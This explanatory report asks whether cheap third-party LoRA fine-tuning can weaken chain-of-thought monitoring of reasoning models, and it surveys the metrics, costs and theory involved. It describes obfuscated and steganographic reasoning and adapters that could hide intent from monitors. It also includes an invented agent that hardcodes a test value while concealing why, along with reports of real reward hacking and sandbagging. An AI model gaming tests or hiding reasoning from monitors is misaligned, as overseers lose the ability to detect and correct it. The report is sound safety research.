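# Does chain-of-thought monitorability survive cheap third-party fine-tuning?

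## What chain-of-thought monitoring is, and who can fine-tune a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or CoT. Most of it is ordinary prose, and AI developers use it as a safeguard. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads the CoT and flags signs that the first model is about to do something its operators would not want.

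The safeguard depends on how the model learned to write its CoT, and training can continue after the developer releases the model. Anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or rent access to them, can train it further. Companies do this to make a general model better at tasks such as reading contracts or writing code in a house style. Further training by anyone other than the developer is called third-party fine-tuning, and it has become cheap. The question is whether it can make a model's CoT much less useful to a monitor, by accident or on purpose, without making the model worse at its tasks.

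### What a monitor gets from the text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the tokens before it. A reasoning model can therefore use the intermediate results it writes in its CoT, much as a person uses scratch paper for a long sum. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker scores the final answer, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good scores. In the basic version of this method, nobody scores the CoT itself.

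Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why monitoring is attractive. Training pushes a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, but it shapes the CoT only to the extent that the CoT contributes to a good answer. The CoT can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a reasoning model that can edit files and run programs, to fix code that fails a test. The test checks that a refund function returns 14.20 for one order. In its CoT, the agent finds that the rounding is wrong in three places and that a proper repair will be slow. It then notes that the test checks only one order and decides to add a line that returns 14.20 for that order. The finished four-line edit passes the test and includes a comment about handling an old order format.

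A monitor that sees only the edit might well let it through, since real programs are full of odd special cases. A monitor that also reads the CoT sees the plan in plain words, and it can block the edit, make the agent try again, or send the case to a person. This agent is invented, but Korbak and colleagues point to real models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their CoTs while exploiting flaws in their own scoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested the advantage more systematically and found that monitors that read the CoT outperformed monitors that saw only actions.

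The practice is already widespread. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes AI monitors in use at AI companies, outside organisations and governments. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that it is common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its CoT, or both.

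### Properties that can come apart

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the material available to it. Published definitions vary a little. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can identify particular aspects of what a model does, such as whether an action will cause harm. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence as material for the judgement. Under both definitions, monitorability depends on what the monitor is looking for. The refund agent's CoT might be excellent evidence about cheating on tests but no evidence about whether the agent favours one supplier's software. Measuring monitorability takes some care, and researchers have proposed several metrics.

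Three further properties describe the text itself. Faithfulness is how well the CoT reflects what determined the answer. Legibility is whether a human reader can understand the CoT without help. Coverage is whether the CoT contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. People often use "transparent" for all three, but the refund agent example shows why they should be kept separate.

The agent's CoT could have explained clearly that old orders need separate handling, when the agent had actually added the special case because of the number in the test. That CoT would be legible but unfaithful, and a reader would understand every sentence and still come away with the wrong cause. A CoT could also be faithful but hard to read, if it were written in clipped fragments, partly in another language and full of abbreviations the model had drifted into using, but each fragment matched a step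 the model took, including the decision to cheat. A third CoT might state truthfully and plainly that the rounding is wrong in three places, then go straight to the edit. It would lack coverage because it left out the step the monitor needed to see.

A monitor can also succeed when the CoT is unfaithful. If the agent gives its false reason about old orders but also mentions that the test tries only one order, a competent monitor has enough information to raise a flag. Korbak and colleagues argue more generally that a CoT can be worth monitoring even if it doesn't completely represent the model's reasoning. A drop in faithfulness after fine-tuning therefore suggests that monitorability may have dropped, but doesn't show that it has.

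Load-bearing reasoning is CoT text that the model needs to complete the task. For the refund agent, the tally of three separate rounding faults may be load-bearing. The decision to cheat probably isn't, since a capable model could take such a short step without writing anything down. Unfortunately, in many realistic cases the misbehaviour takes less thought than the honest work around it.

CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about what its CoT contains or looks like. This ability is a safety concern because a model that can leave a topic out of its CoT on request, and still finish the task, may also be able to do so unasked. OpenAI uses controllability and performance without any CoT as two proxies for monitorability.

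Researchers call reasoning obfuscated when the CoT no longer reveals misbehaviour that is still taking place. The CoT may simply leave the reasoning out, as in the one that skipped the decision to cheat. In two other forms, the reasoning is in the CoT but readers can't recover it. Encoded reasoning is unreadable and is not disguised as innocent text, while steganographic reasoning is hidden in text that appears to be about something else. A monitor can notice gibberish, and a deployer can adopt a rule of distrusting it, but steganographic text gives no such cue because it reads like relevant prose.

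### Why researchers called monitorability fragile

Korbak and colleagues published a joint position paper in July 2025. Its forty or so authors came from competing companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta), UK AISI and several smaller organisations. They recommended CoT monitoring but warned that it "may be fragile".

They gave two reasons why CoTs are monitorable at all, and trusted the second less. They did not know how much each had contributed to the success of monitoring so far. The first reason is necessity. On hard enough problems, models of the current design have to use the CoT as working memory, so some of the reasoning must appear there. But humans can understand what a model writes there only "by default", because models learn from human text and continue to write like it. The second reason is propensity. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to.

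More training seems able to change both propensity and this default. Necessity seems harder to change because it comes from the architecture, which the usual kinds of fine-tuning don't alter.

The paper lists four ways in which monitorability could decay:

- Developers may scale up reinforcement learning on final answers, with less human-written or human-rated data to hold the CoT to readable English.
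- They may train the CoT directly, to make it shorter, better in style or free of offensive content, and so loosen its tie to how the model decides.
- They may train only the answers to please a rater and shift the CoT anyway, because the same weights produce both.
- They may adopt new architectures that carry out long reasoning internally and never need to put it into words.

The second item includes monitor pressure, which is training that rewards or penalises a model according to what a monitor finds in its CoT. The concern is that the model will learn to stop mentioning misbehaviour but continue to misbehave.

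In 2025, readers would naturally have taken all four as hazards of the developer's own training runs. The recommendations were also for developers, who were advised to evaluate monitorability, publish the results in the system card (the document released with a model), and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train further or deploy. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, likewise attributed the danger to technical and commercial pressures on AI development.

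A third party with a modest budget won't invent a new architecture, but it can penalise long CoTs, reward tidy ones, or train on answers alone, and it can do so after the developer has measured monitorability. A system card describes the weights that the developer released, so once a customer changes those weights, the published monitorability score applies to a different model. The same problem affects safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats monitorability as a central support of its own safety cases, and a third party who relies on it in the same way has to show that it still holds after fine-tuning.

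### Adapters and the arithmetic of LoRA

Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix, which for a big model takes a great deal of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the released matrices frozen and trains a small correction to each. Call the frozen matrix W, with m rows and n columns. The adapted layer uses

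W + BA

in place of W. Here B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r, the rank, is a small number that the person doing the training picks in advance. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two add entry by entry. Training touches only B and A, which together hold mr + rn = r(m + n) numbers, against mn in W. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, write the same construction with the two letters swapped and a scaling constant in front.

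A 4096 × 4096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 32, which Ashkboos and colleagues used throughout, B and A together hold 32 × (4096 + 4096) = 262,144, about 1.6% as many. At two bytes per number, B and A take up about half a megabyte, and W takes up about 34. The full set of B and A matrices for a model is called an adapter, and it fits in a file small enough to email or post on a website. A deployer can load the adapter alongside the original model, or permanently add BA to W, which produces what looks like an ordinary model of the original size.

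Training 1.6% of the numbers can change more than 1.6% of the model's behaviour, because BA has an entry in every position of W and can therefore change all 16.8 million entries. The rank limits how those entries can change together, since each column of the correction is a mixture of the same 32 columns of B. This limit doesn't prevent the correction from affecting whatever in the model governs how it writes its CoT. Ashkboos and colleagues note earlier findings that LoRA often learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but can match it given enough capacity and careful tuning.

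### What the training costs, and on which models

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, rents out LoRA training through its Tinker service. The company's *Models & Pricing* lists a price per million training tokens for each model. The table shows some of these prices and the cost of one pass over ten million tokens, or 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each.

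| Model | Total parameters | Price per million training tokens | Cost of ten million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $4.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | $0.737 | $7.37 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | $4.98 | $49.80 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | $14.58 | $145.80 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $320.00 |

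The last three prices are for versions that accept very long inputs, which cost more to train. Failed runs and data preparation add to the cost. Reinforcement learning also costs more than training on fixed examples, because the model generates its own attempts and Thinking Machines Lab bills for those separately, at $12.15 per million tokens for GLM-5.3. A plain run on the largest model in the table still costs a few hundred dollars at most.

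The other expense of fine-tuning, skilled labour, is shrinking. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, described a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned another model, Qwen3.5-4B, by itself. It wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training schemes and corrected its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426. The company reported that the tuned model's prediction error on unseen data was about 15% lower than the original's.

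These models are strong, and their weights are open, meaning that anyone can download them. The Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families come from Chinese developers. In the US, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced a 975-billion-parameter reasoning model in July, with its full weights available. Inkling 2 Small followed on 6 November, with its weights due a week later. 智东西 reported that it scored 31 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from its predecessor's 13, and that it would lead all open-weight models from outside China on that day's ranking. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron models are also open.

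OpenAI does not release the weights of its flagship models. According to its *Pricing* page, it is also winding down the platform for fine-tuning its closed models and has closed it to new users. Existing customers can still start jobs for some months, including on the reasoning model o4-mini at $100 per hour of training. Newcomers who want to fine-tune a reasoning model in late 2026 will therefore mostly have to use an open-weight one.

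### Who trains and who monitors

A less monitorable chain of thought does harm only if someone was relying on the monitor, so it is useful to ask who fine-tunes the model and who relies on the monitor. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead classify attackers by whether they have access to the training data, the weights, a platform for sharing adapters, or a hosted fine-tuning service. Their classification suits security work, where there is always an attacker, but it is less useful for monitoring because one of the most ordinary cases involves no attacker.

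**A well-meaning deployer that monitors its own model.** A bank fine-tunes GLM-5.3 on its own reports, deploys it as an agent, and monitors its CoT. The risk is that the bank tests only what it trained for and assumes the rest carried over. Work by Ashkboos and colleagues shows how careful testing can still leave the CoT unexamined. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 200,000 financial headlines and kept a run only if it beat the original model at classifying headlines and also on general knowledge, graduate-level science and following instructions. Five runs that trained on labels alone passed. But the team ran every evaluation with the model's thinking mode switched off, which was sensible for a study of headline classification. A bank that used the same protocol and then deployed its model with thinking switched on would not have tested the CoT it was relying on its monitor to read.

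**A customer of a hosted service, where the host monitors.** Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which the customer supplies the data, training code and rewards, while the host runs the processors and stores the results. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar arrangement for open models, in which the customer owns the resulting model. If the host also runs the finished model and monitors its CoT for misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, the host relies on the CoT but the customer chose the training signal. Most customers will have no wish to evade the monitor, and any damage they do to it will be accidental, like the bank's. A customer who did want to evade it could try to do so directly, through the choice of data and rewards. The host's one real advantage is that it holds the tuned weights and can test them before serving the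 model to anyone.

**A deployer that installs a stranger's adapter.** Li and colleagues say that open sharing of LoRA adapters is commonplace, and that an attacker need only publish a doctored adapter and wait for others to download and merge it. The deployer wants its monitor to work, as the bank does, but unlike the bank it doesn't know what was in the training data. It has only the adapter's weights and a description by someone it has never met. That person may have been malicious or merely careless about CoTs, and the weights don't show which. Whether tests can tell a damaged adapter from a sound one is a separate empirical question.

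In all three cases, somebody relies on a monitor in good faith but did not control, or did not measure, the fine-tuning that might have weakened it. So it matters to the bank, the host and the installer whether monitorability tends to survive fine-tuning, and whether they could tell if it didn't.

**A deployer that wants no monitoring** can download open weights and run them on private hardware, without a monitor, for purposes a monitor would flag. Many open models also let the user turn off the CoT. Thinking Machines Lab classes Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Inkling 2 Small as hybrids, which reason by default and stop when the user changes a setting. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro always write a CoT, but the deployer doesn't have to read it. This deployer has no reason to train an adapter that disguises the reasoning, because nobody else sees it. The danger may be serious, but it comes from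 the availability of the weights, and CoT monitorability that survived all fine-tuning would not reduce it.

Incident investigation is a small exception. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats working out what happened after an incident as part of oversight. If the deployer kept logs, an investigator who later obtained them would in effect be monitoring the model, and a disguised CoT would mislead them.

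## How monitorability is measured before and after fine-tuning

The bank, the host and the installer all need to compare how well the same monitor does on the original model and on the tuned one. OpenAI has published much of what is needed to score monitors, and outsiders can use a good deal of it. But fine-tuning can change how often a model misbehaves, how accurate it is and how long it thinks. Some scores change with these, even if the CoT reveals as much as before.

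### Finding out what the monitor should have seen

To score a monitor, researchers need some independent knowledge of what the model did or why. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's account of the work in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations of three types.

In an intervention evaluation, the tester changes something in the prompt and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, the tester might add a hint that points to option B to a multiple-choice science question. The model answers many times with the hint and many times without it. If the model chooses B more often with the hint, the hint produced some of those answers, and the monitor has to find signs of the hint's influence in the CoT.

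A process evaluation uses problems with only a few valid solutions. Human experts list these solutions, such as the sets of theorems that solve a physics problem, and a model that gets the right answer has presumably used one of them. The score is the share of correct answers for which the monitor finds a complete listed solution in the CoT. This score doesn't measure false alarms, and it understates the monitorability of a model that solves the problem in a way the experts didn't think of.

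In an outcome-property evaluation, the tester can identify the relevant property from the model's output. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) uses an OpenAI evaluation of this type that asks questions about a chart but leaves the chart out. A grader reads the final answer and labels whether the model bluffed or admitted that the chart was missing. The monitor sees the CoT but not the answer, and has to predict the label. A test of the refund agent would also be an outcome-property evaluation, since anyone who reads the agent's edit closely can find the special case.

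Outcome-property evaluations come closest to a monitor's real job. Intervention evaluations are easier to build in bulk, because a hint can be added to almost any question, but a model that follows a hint has usually done nothing wrong. A good score on an intervention evaluation shows that the model discloses what influenced its answers, but not that it would disclose a plan to cheat.

### The intervention score, step by step

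Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Recall is hard to compute on an intervention evaluation because some of the B answers would have been B without the hint, and nobody can tell which ones.

*Monitoring Monitorability* got round this by working out how many hint-driven answers there must be at the least. Let p₁ be the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer with the hint present, and p₀ the rate without it. Then

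R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the hinted answers, among runs with the hint, that the hint can have caused. Suppose p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.2. In 100 runs with the hint, the model answers B 60 times. About 20 of those at most would have been B regardless, so the hint caused at least 40, and R is 40/60, or about 0.67.

The next step divides the observed recall by R and caps the result at 1:

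adjusted sensitivity = min(1, observed recall / R)

If the monitor flags 30 of the 60 B answers, its observed recall is 0.5 and its adjusted sensitivity is 0.75. The adjustment excludes 20 answers that the hint may not have influenced, so that failing to flag them doesn't lower the monitor's score.

A monitor that flagged every CoT would have perfect recall, so the score also has to include specificity. There are two specificities, one from runs in which the model saw the hint and didn't give the hinted answer, and one from runs without any hint. The full score multiplies adjusted sensitivity by their geometric mean:

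score = adjusted sensitivity × √(specificity with hint × specificity without hint)

OpenAI calls this g-mean². If both specificities are 0.9, the monitor in the example scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

### Why the adjusted sensitivity is only an upper bound

The figure of 0.75 is generous. It assumes that all 30 flags landed on the 40 answers that the hint caused, and nothing in the data guarantees this. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved in October that adjusted sensitivity is an upper bound on the quantity a tester actually wants. They call that quantity causal recall: the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. In the worst case, 20 of the 30 flags fell on answers that would have been B anyway, which leaves 10 flags for the 40 that the hint caused, a causal recall of 0.25. The general lower bound is

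max(0, (observed recall + R − 1) / R)

and with an observed recall of 0.5 and R at two thirds it comes to the same 0.25. So one set of results is compatible with a monitor that catches three quarters of the hint-driven answers and with one that catches a quarter. More runs won't close the gap, because the uncertainty is about what each run would have produced without the hint. The gap does close when the model never gives the hinted answer unprompted. Then p₀ is 0, R is 1, and both bounds equal the observed recall. According to Fu and colleagues, an OpenAI research note of 20 October derived equivalent bounds.

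This matters for before-and-after comparisons because fine-tuning can shift p₀. Suppose the tuned model answers B without the hint 30% of the time, up from 20%, and everything else stays the same, including the monitor's 30 flags out of 60. R drops to 0.5, the adjusted sensitivity rises from 0.75 to 1, and the lower bound falls from 0.25 to 0. A tester who computed only the standard score would report a large improvement, even though the monitor flags as many answers as before.

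Fu and colleagues found such a disagreement. After one training run on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points out of 100 on a logic task with answer cues, while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22. They recommend reporting both scores. Even a rise in both doesn't prove that causal recall went up, since the true value could have moved from near the top of the old range to near the bottom of the new one.

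### Scores that shift when behaviour shifts

If a hint has no effect on the model, there is nothing for the monitor to find. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such cases misled OpenAI. The company runs each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and at first kept every question where p₁ exceeded p₀. Nearly half the questions with no real effect will pass that test by chance. The monitor's score then drops because it missed an influence that was never there.

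During one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, monitorability seemed to fall on a sandbagging evaluation, where the prompt gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging. It still got questions wrong, but often with a different wrong answer from the one the prompt suggested. Their revised procedure uses 60% of the runs on each question to decide whether the intervention has a clear effect (more than 1.96 standard errors above zero) and computes the score from the other 40%. If fewer than a tenth of the questions qualify, OpenAI reports no score. From about step 600 of the training run, too few questions qualified, and the apparent drop disappeared. A bank could see the same false drop if its fine-tuning happened to make its model less suggestible.

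Fine-tuning also changes which questions are usable. Fu and colleagues therefore compare the original and tuned models only on questions where the intervention increased the target behaviour in both. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes questions where fine-tuning made the model newly susceptible to the intervention, which a safety team would probably want to examine separately.

A similar problem affects F1, a popular score that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that *Monitoring Monitorability* preferred a score built from sensitivity and specificity because F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs has an F1 of 0.84 if half of all runs contain misbehaviour. If fine-tuning cuts misbehaviour to 5%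 of runs and these two rates stay the same, F1 falls to 0.43, while sensitivity times specificity stays at 0.72.

The monitor also has to stay the same before and after fine-tuning. On the same CoTs from the untuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Fu and colleagues obtained an upper-bound score of about 60 with Llama 3.3 70B as the monitor and 76 with GPT-OSS-120B. That difference is larger than the change in this score that any of their training methods produced on that model.

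### Marking the text, and predicting from it

All the scores so far need a known influence, solution or misdeed. It takes less work to have a language model judge the CoT directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt for this. The judge gives each CoT one score from 0 to 4 for legibility and another for coverage. A 4 for coverage means that a person with the user's expertise could follow the CoT to the model's output without supplying any non-trivial step. The two scores are independent, so a CoT in a language the user can't read may get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

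Emmons and colleagues score only hard problems, on which the model presumably needs its CoT, and only correct answers, so that confused reasoning isn't counted as a lack of transparency. To test the judge, they deliberately damaged good CoTs. Garbling the text reduced legibility scores to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting reasoning steps lowered coverage scores, while legibility often stayed high. Undamaged CoTs from five reasoning models averaged between 97% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95% and 99.4% for coverage.

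Because the starting marks are so high, a large fall after fine-tuning would be easy to see. The test needs only some hard questions with known answers, so it suits the bank as a first check. But a model that copied the answer from a leaked key and then wrote out a textbook derivation would get full marks. Emmons and colleagues say their marks don't measure faithfulness and can't replace stress tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor. The legibility mark can also raise a false alarm, because it penalises a CoT that switches language, even though an AI monitor might be able to read the other language.

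Simulatability gain comes from older research on explaining models. An observer tries to predict the model's answer twice, once from the question alone and once with the CoT as well:

gain = accuracy with the CoT − accuracy without it

If the observer is right 60% of the time from the question alone and 84% of the time with the CoT, the gain is 0.24. Some researchers divide this by the largest possible gain, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which gives 0.6.

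The obvious weakness of this measure is that many CoTs end by stating the answer, which the observer can copy without learning how the model decided. One remedy is to have the observer predict the model's answer to an altered question, for instance with the hint removed. Fine-tuning creates a worse problem because it can change the baseline, which is the observer's accuracy without the CoT. Suppose training on financial headlines makes the model so predictable that the observer is now right 80% of the time without the CoT and 88% with it. The gain has dropped to 0.08 although the observer's predictions from the CoT have improved. The measure also averages over everything the model does, so a model that cheats once in a thousand runs and conceals it each time would score almost as well as one that never cheats.

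### Controllability as a proxy

CoT controllability is an attractive measure because it is easy to test. The tester tells the model to avoid a word in its CoT, or to write the CoT in capitals, and a short program checks whether the model complied. OpenAI uses controllability as a proxy for monitorability but calls it imperfect. If the proxy works, more controllable models should be less monitorable.

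Van Deventer and colleagues tested this across twelve models, using eight control tasks. Three tasks add something to the CoT, such as a number before each sentence, three change its style, and two suppress either a given word or the first person. They then ranked the models on each task, ranked them again on six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, and computed the correlation between the rankings, which can range from −1 to 1.

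The eight tasks don't seem to measure a single ability. The addition and style tasks correlated with one another at 0.61 on average, and the two suppression tasks at 0.74. Between the two groups, the average was −0.29. Their relation to monitorability differed too:

| Monitorability evaluation | Six addition and style tasks | Avoiding a word | Avoiding the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics solutions (process) | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
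| Science questions with hints (intervention) | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

In these two evaluations, suppression showed the predicted relation, while addition and style showed the opposite. Results from the other four were less consistent. Two of the intervention evaluations showed mostly weak correlations. The missing-chart test gave mixed results for addition and style, and weak negative correlations for suppression. On Scruples, which tests whether a model goes along with a user's bad moral judgement, every control task, including suppression, correlated positively with monitorability.

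The sample has only twelve models, and their scores are close enough that ranking them is difficult. On the physics evaluation, all twelve scored between 0.87 and 0.96, and the uncertainty on a single model's score was often about half that range. On Scruples, every model scored between 0 and 0.22. Van Deventer and colleagues call their correlations descriptive, which seems right.

They also doubt that the addition and style tasks test the ability that matters, since avoiding a word is different from concealing a plan. Many of these tasks also require the model to abandon its usual way of starting a CoT, which it wouldn't need to do to slip in a false reason halfway through.

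These correlations are also of limited use for fine-tuning because they compare different models, built by different companies, while the bank wants to know what happens when one model's controllability changes. Van Deventer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reilly Haskins, Bilal Chughtai and Joshua Engels that comes closer to addressing this. It found that controllability predicted how far models obfuscated their CoTs after training on documents about monitoring. Control over how sentences begin, which is an addition task, was predictive, but control over letter case was not. It would therefore be premature to treat suppression as the only dangerous kind of control. A jump in controllability after fine-tuning is a good reason to run a proper monitorability test, but neither a jump nor a low score can replace that test.

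### What "survives" has to mean

For monitorability to survive fine-tuning, the same monitor must catch as large a share of misbehaviour from the tuned model's chain of thought as it did from the original's, with the same number of false alarms. The tuned model must also do its task at least as well as the original.

The accuracy condition keeps the focus on adapters that pass ordinary testing, since that testing would catch an adapter that ruined the model along with its CoT. Accuracy also interacts with CoT length. OpenAI found that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, so it ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at points where the models were equally capable. A deployer can do the same, and should also test the setting it will use. If the tuned model matches the original's accuracy with half the text and the monitor catches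 less as a result, the deployer has still lost monitorability.

The acceptable false-alarm rate should be set before the models are compared, because a monitor usually outputs a suspicion score and someone has to choose the score at which it flags a run. Suppose the original model's CoTs let the monitor catch 80% of misbehaviour while flagging 1% of harmless runs. At the same threshold it still catches 80% on the tuned model, but the model's new style makes it flag 6% of harmless runs. That is too many to review, so the deployer raises the threshold until the rate is back to 1%, and recall falls to 55%. The original 80% should be compared with this 55%, since both are measured at the same false-alarm rate. Multiplying sensitivity by specificity can hide this kind of loss. A monitor with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 scores 0.72, as does one with 0.75 and 0.96, but the first flags 20%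 of harmless runs and the second flags 4%.

Measuring recall also requires cases of misbehaviour, labelled from the model's actions rather than its CoT. If fine-tuning has stopped the refund agent from cheating altogether, recall on cheating is undefined, and the tester should report that the test no longer applies. More often, cheating becomes rarer, and the cheating that remains may be of a different kind. An agent that gives up its crude cheats and keeps its subtle ones will show a drop in recall even if it writes about each kind as openly as before, so the tester should compare recall separately for each kind of cheating when there are enough cases.

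Small samples of misbehaving runs often can't show whether fine-tuning has reduced a monitor's recall. If the true recall is 0.8, a sample of 20 such runs gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.09, which is too large to distinguish a ten-point drop from noise. With 200 runs from each model, the standard error is just under 0.03.

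## Theory: when reasoning must appear in the text and when it can be hidden

Of the two reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for monitorability, theory can make only necessity precise, because necessity depends on how much a model can compute without writing.

### How much a model can compute without writing

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer produces each token in a forward pass through a fixed stack of layers, where each layer uses what the layer below computed for the current token and all earlier ones. A result computed near the top of the stack can reach the lower layers only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to the next pass. A chain of dependent steps that never enters the text therefore can't be longer than a single forward pass allows, however long the context is.

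This limits serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before, much more than parallel work. A circuit can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on. But if each of 1,024 updates to an account depends in some complicated way on the balance left by the previous one, the circuit may need about 1,024 rounds.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, gave a name to the length of the longest chain a model can compute between two pieces of readable text. They call it opaque serial depth, and they count it by breaking the model's arithmetic into operations on at most two numbers. For Google's open Gemma 3 models it came to at most 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 at 27 billion. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An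 Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, approximate the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 36 layers, a d of 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, the depth is 36 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,880. If the same model writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, it can chain up to 1,000 passes, or nearly 2.9 million steps.

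Complexity theorists reached a similar conclusion by sorting problems into classes. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a CoT inside a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. A long enough CoT takes them beyond TC⁰, and with an unlimited one they can simulate any computer program. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that each written step in effect adds another shallow circuit. But a few steps don't help much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the model stays inside TC⁰ if the length of its CoT grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which means about 20 steps for a million tokens.

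These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't establish when a particular model, such as GLM-5.3, has to start writing. A few thousand serial steps are more than enough for a short decision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems, so a model should struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. However, the refund agent's decision to cheat needs hardly any planning.

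An adapter can't raise the limit, because adding BA to W doesn't change the number of layers or the size of any matrix, so the same formula applies to the tuned model. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to be unaffected by prompting, reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The choice of base model matters more. They found that Kimi-K3 has considerably more depth per layer than standard transformers, although no open reasoning model exceeded a total depth of 17,000.

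But the measure doesn't capture two changes that fine-tuning can make. Fine-tuning can teach a model to do several formerly written steps in one forward pass, which uses more of the available depth without increasing it. It can also turn the CoT into gibberish, which the measure counts the same as clear text. The architecture therefore guarantees only that a long enough computation passes through tokens, and whether anyone can read those tokens depends on training.

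### Reasoning that computes and reasoning that rationalises

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the best-known case for relying on the necessity of CoT in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish a CoT that carries out the computation from one that rationalises an answer the model could have given without it. A model can drop a rationalising CoT, or replace it with a different explanation, without losing accuracy.

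Dhoot (2026), who replicated part of the work in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, describes one of the original experiments. Gemini models answered hard multiple-choice science questions, some with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. When the hint stated the option directly, the models chose it much more often than they did without a hint, and they often didn't mention the hint. When they had to calculate which option the hint pointed to, they chose it barely more often than chance would explain, and they showed the calculation when they followed the hint.

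In another experiment, which METR describes, Google DeepMind had models solve science problems while disguising their reasoning as work on a different subject. It used 59 problems for which Gemini 2.0 Flash needed a CoT, and neither that model nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade the monitor without a significant loss of accuracy. METR repeated the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o on 152 problems and got the same result. It scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen disguised run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o-mini, a weak monitor, scored 0.822, and o3 scored 0.943.

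Those runs used step-by-step answers with the models' reasoning mode off. With it on, the monitor caught nearly every run, because the models began by writing out their plan to disguise the reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because METR had reused instructions optimised for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which may not be the most effective ones for other models. All these attempts also relied on prompting, and METR cautions that a model trained against a monitor might behave differently.

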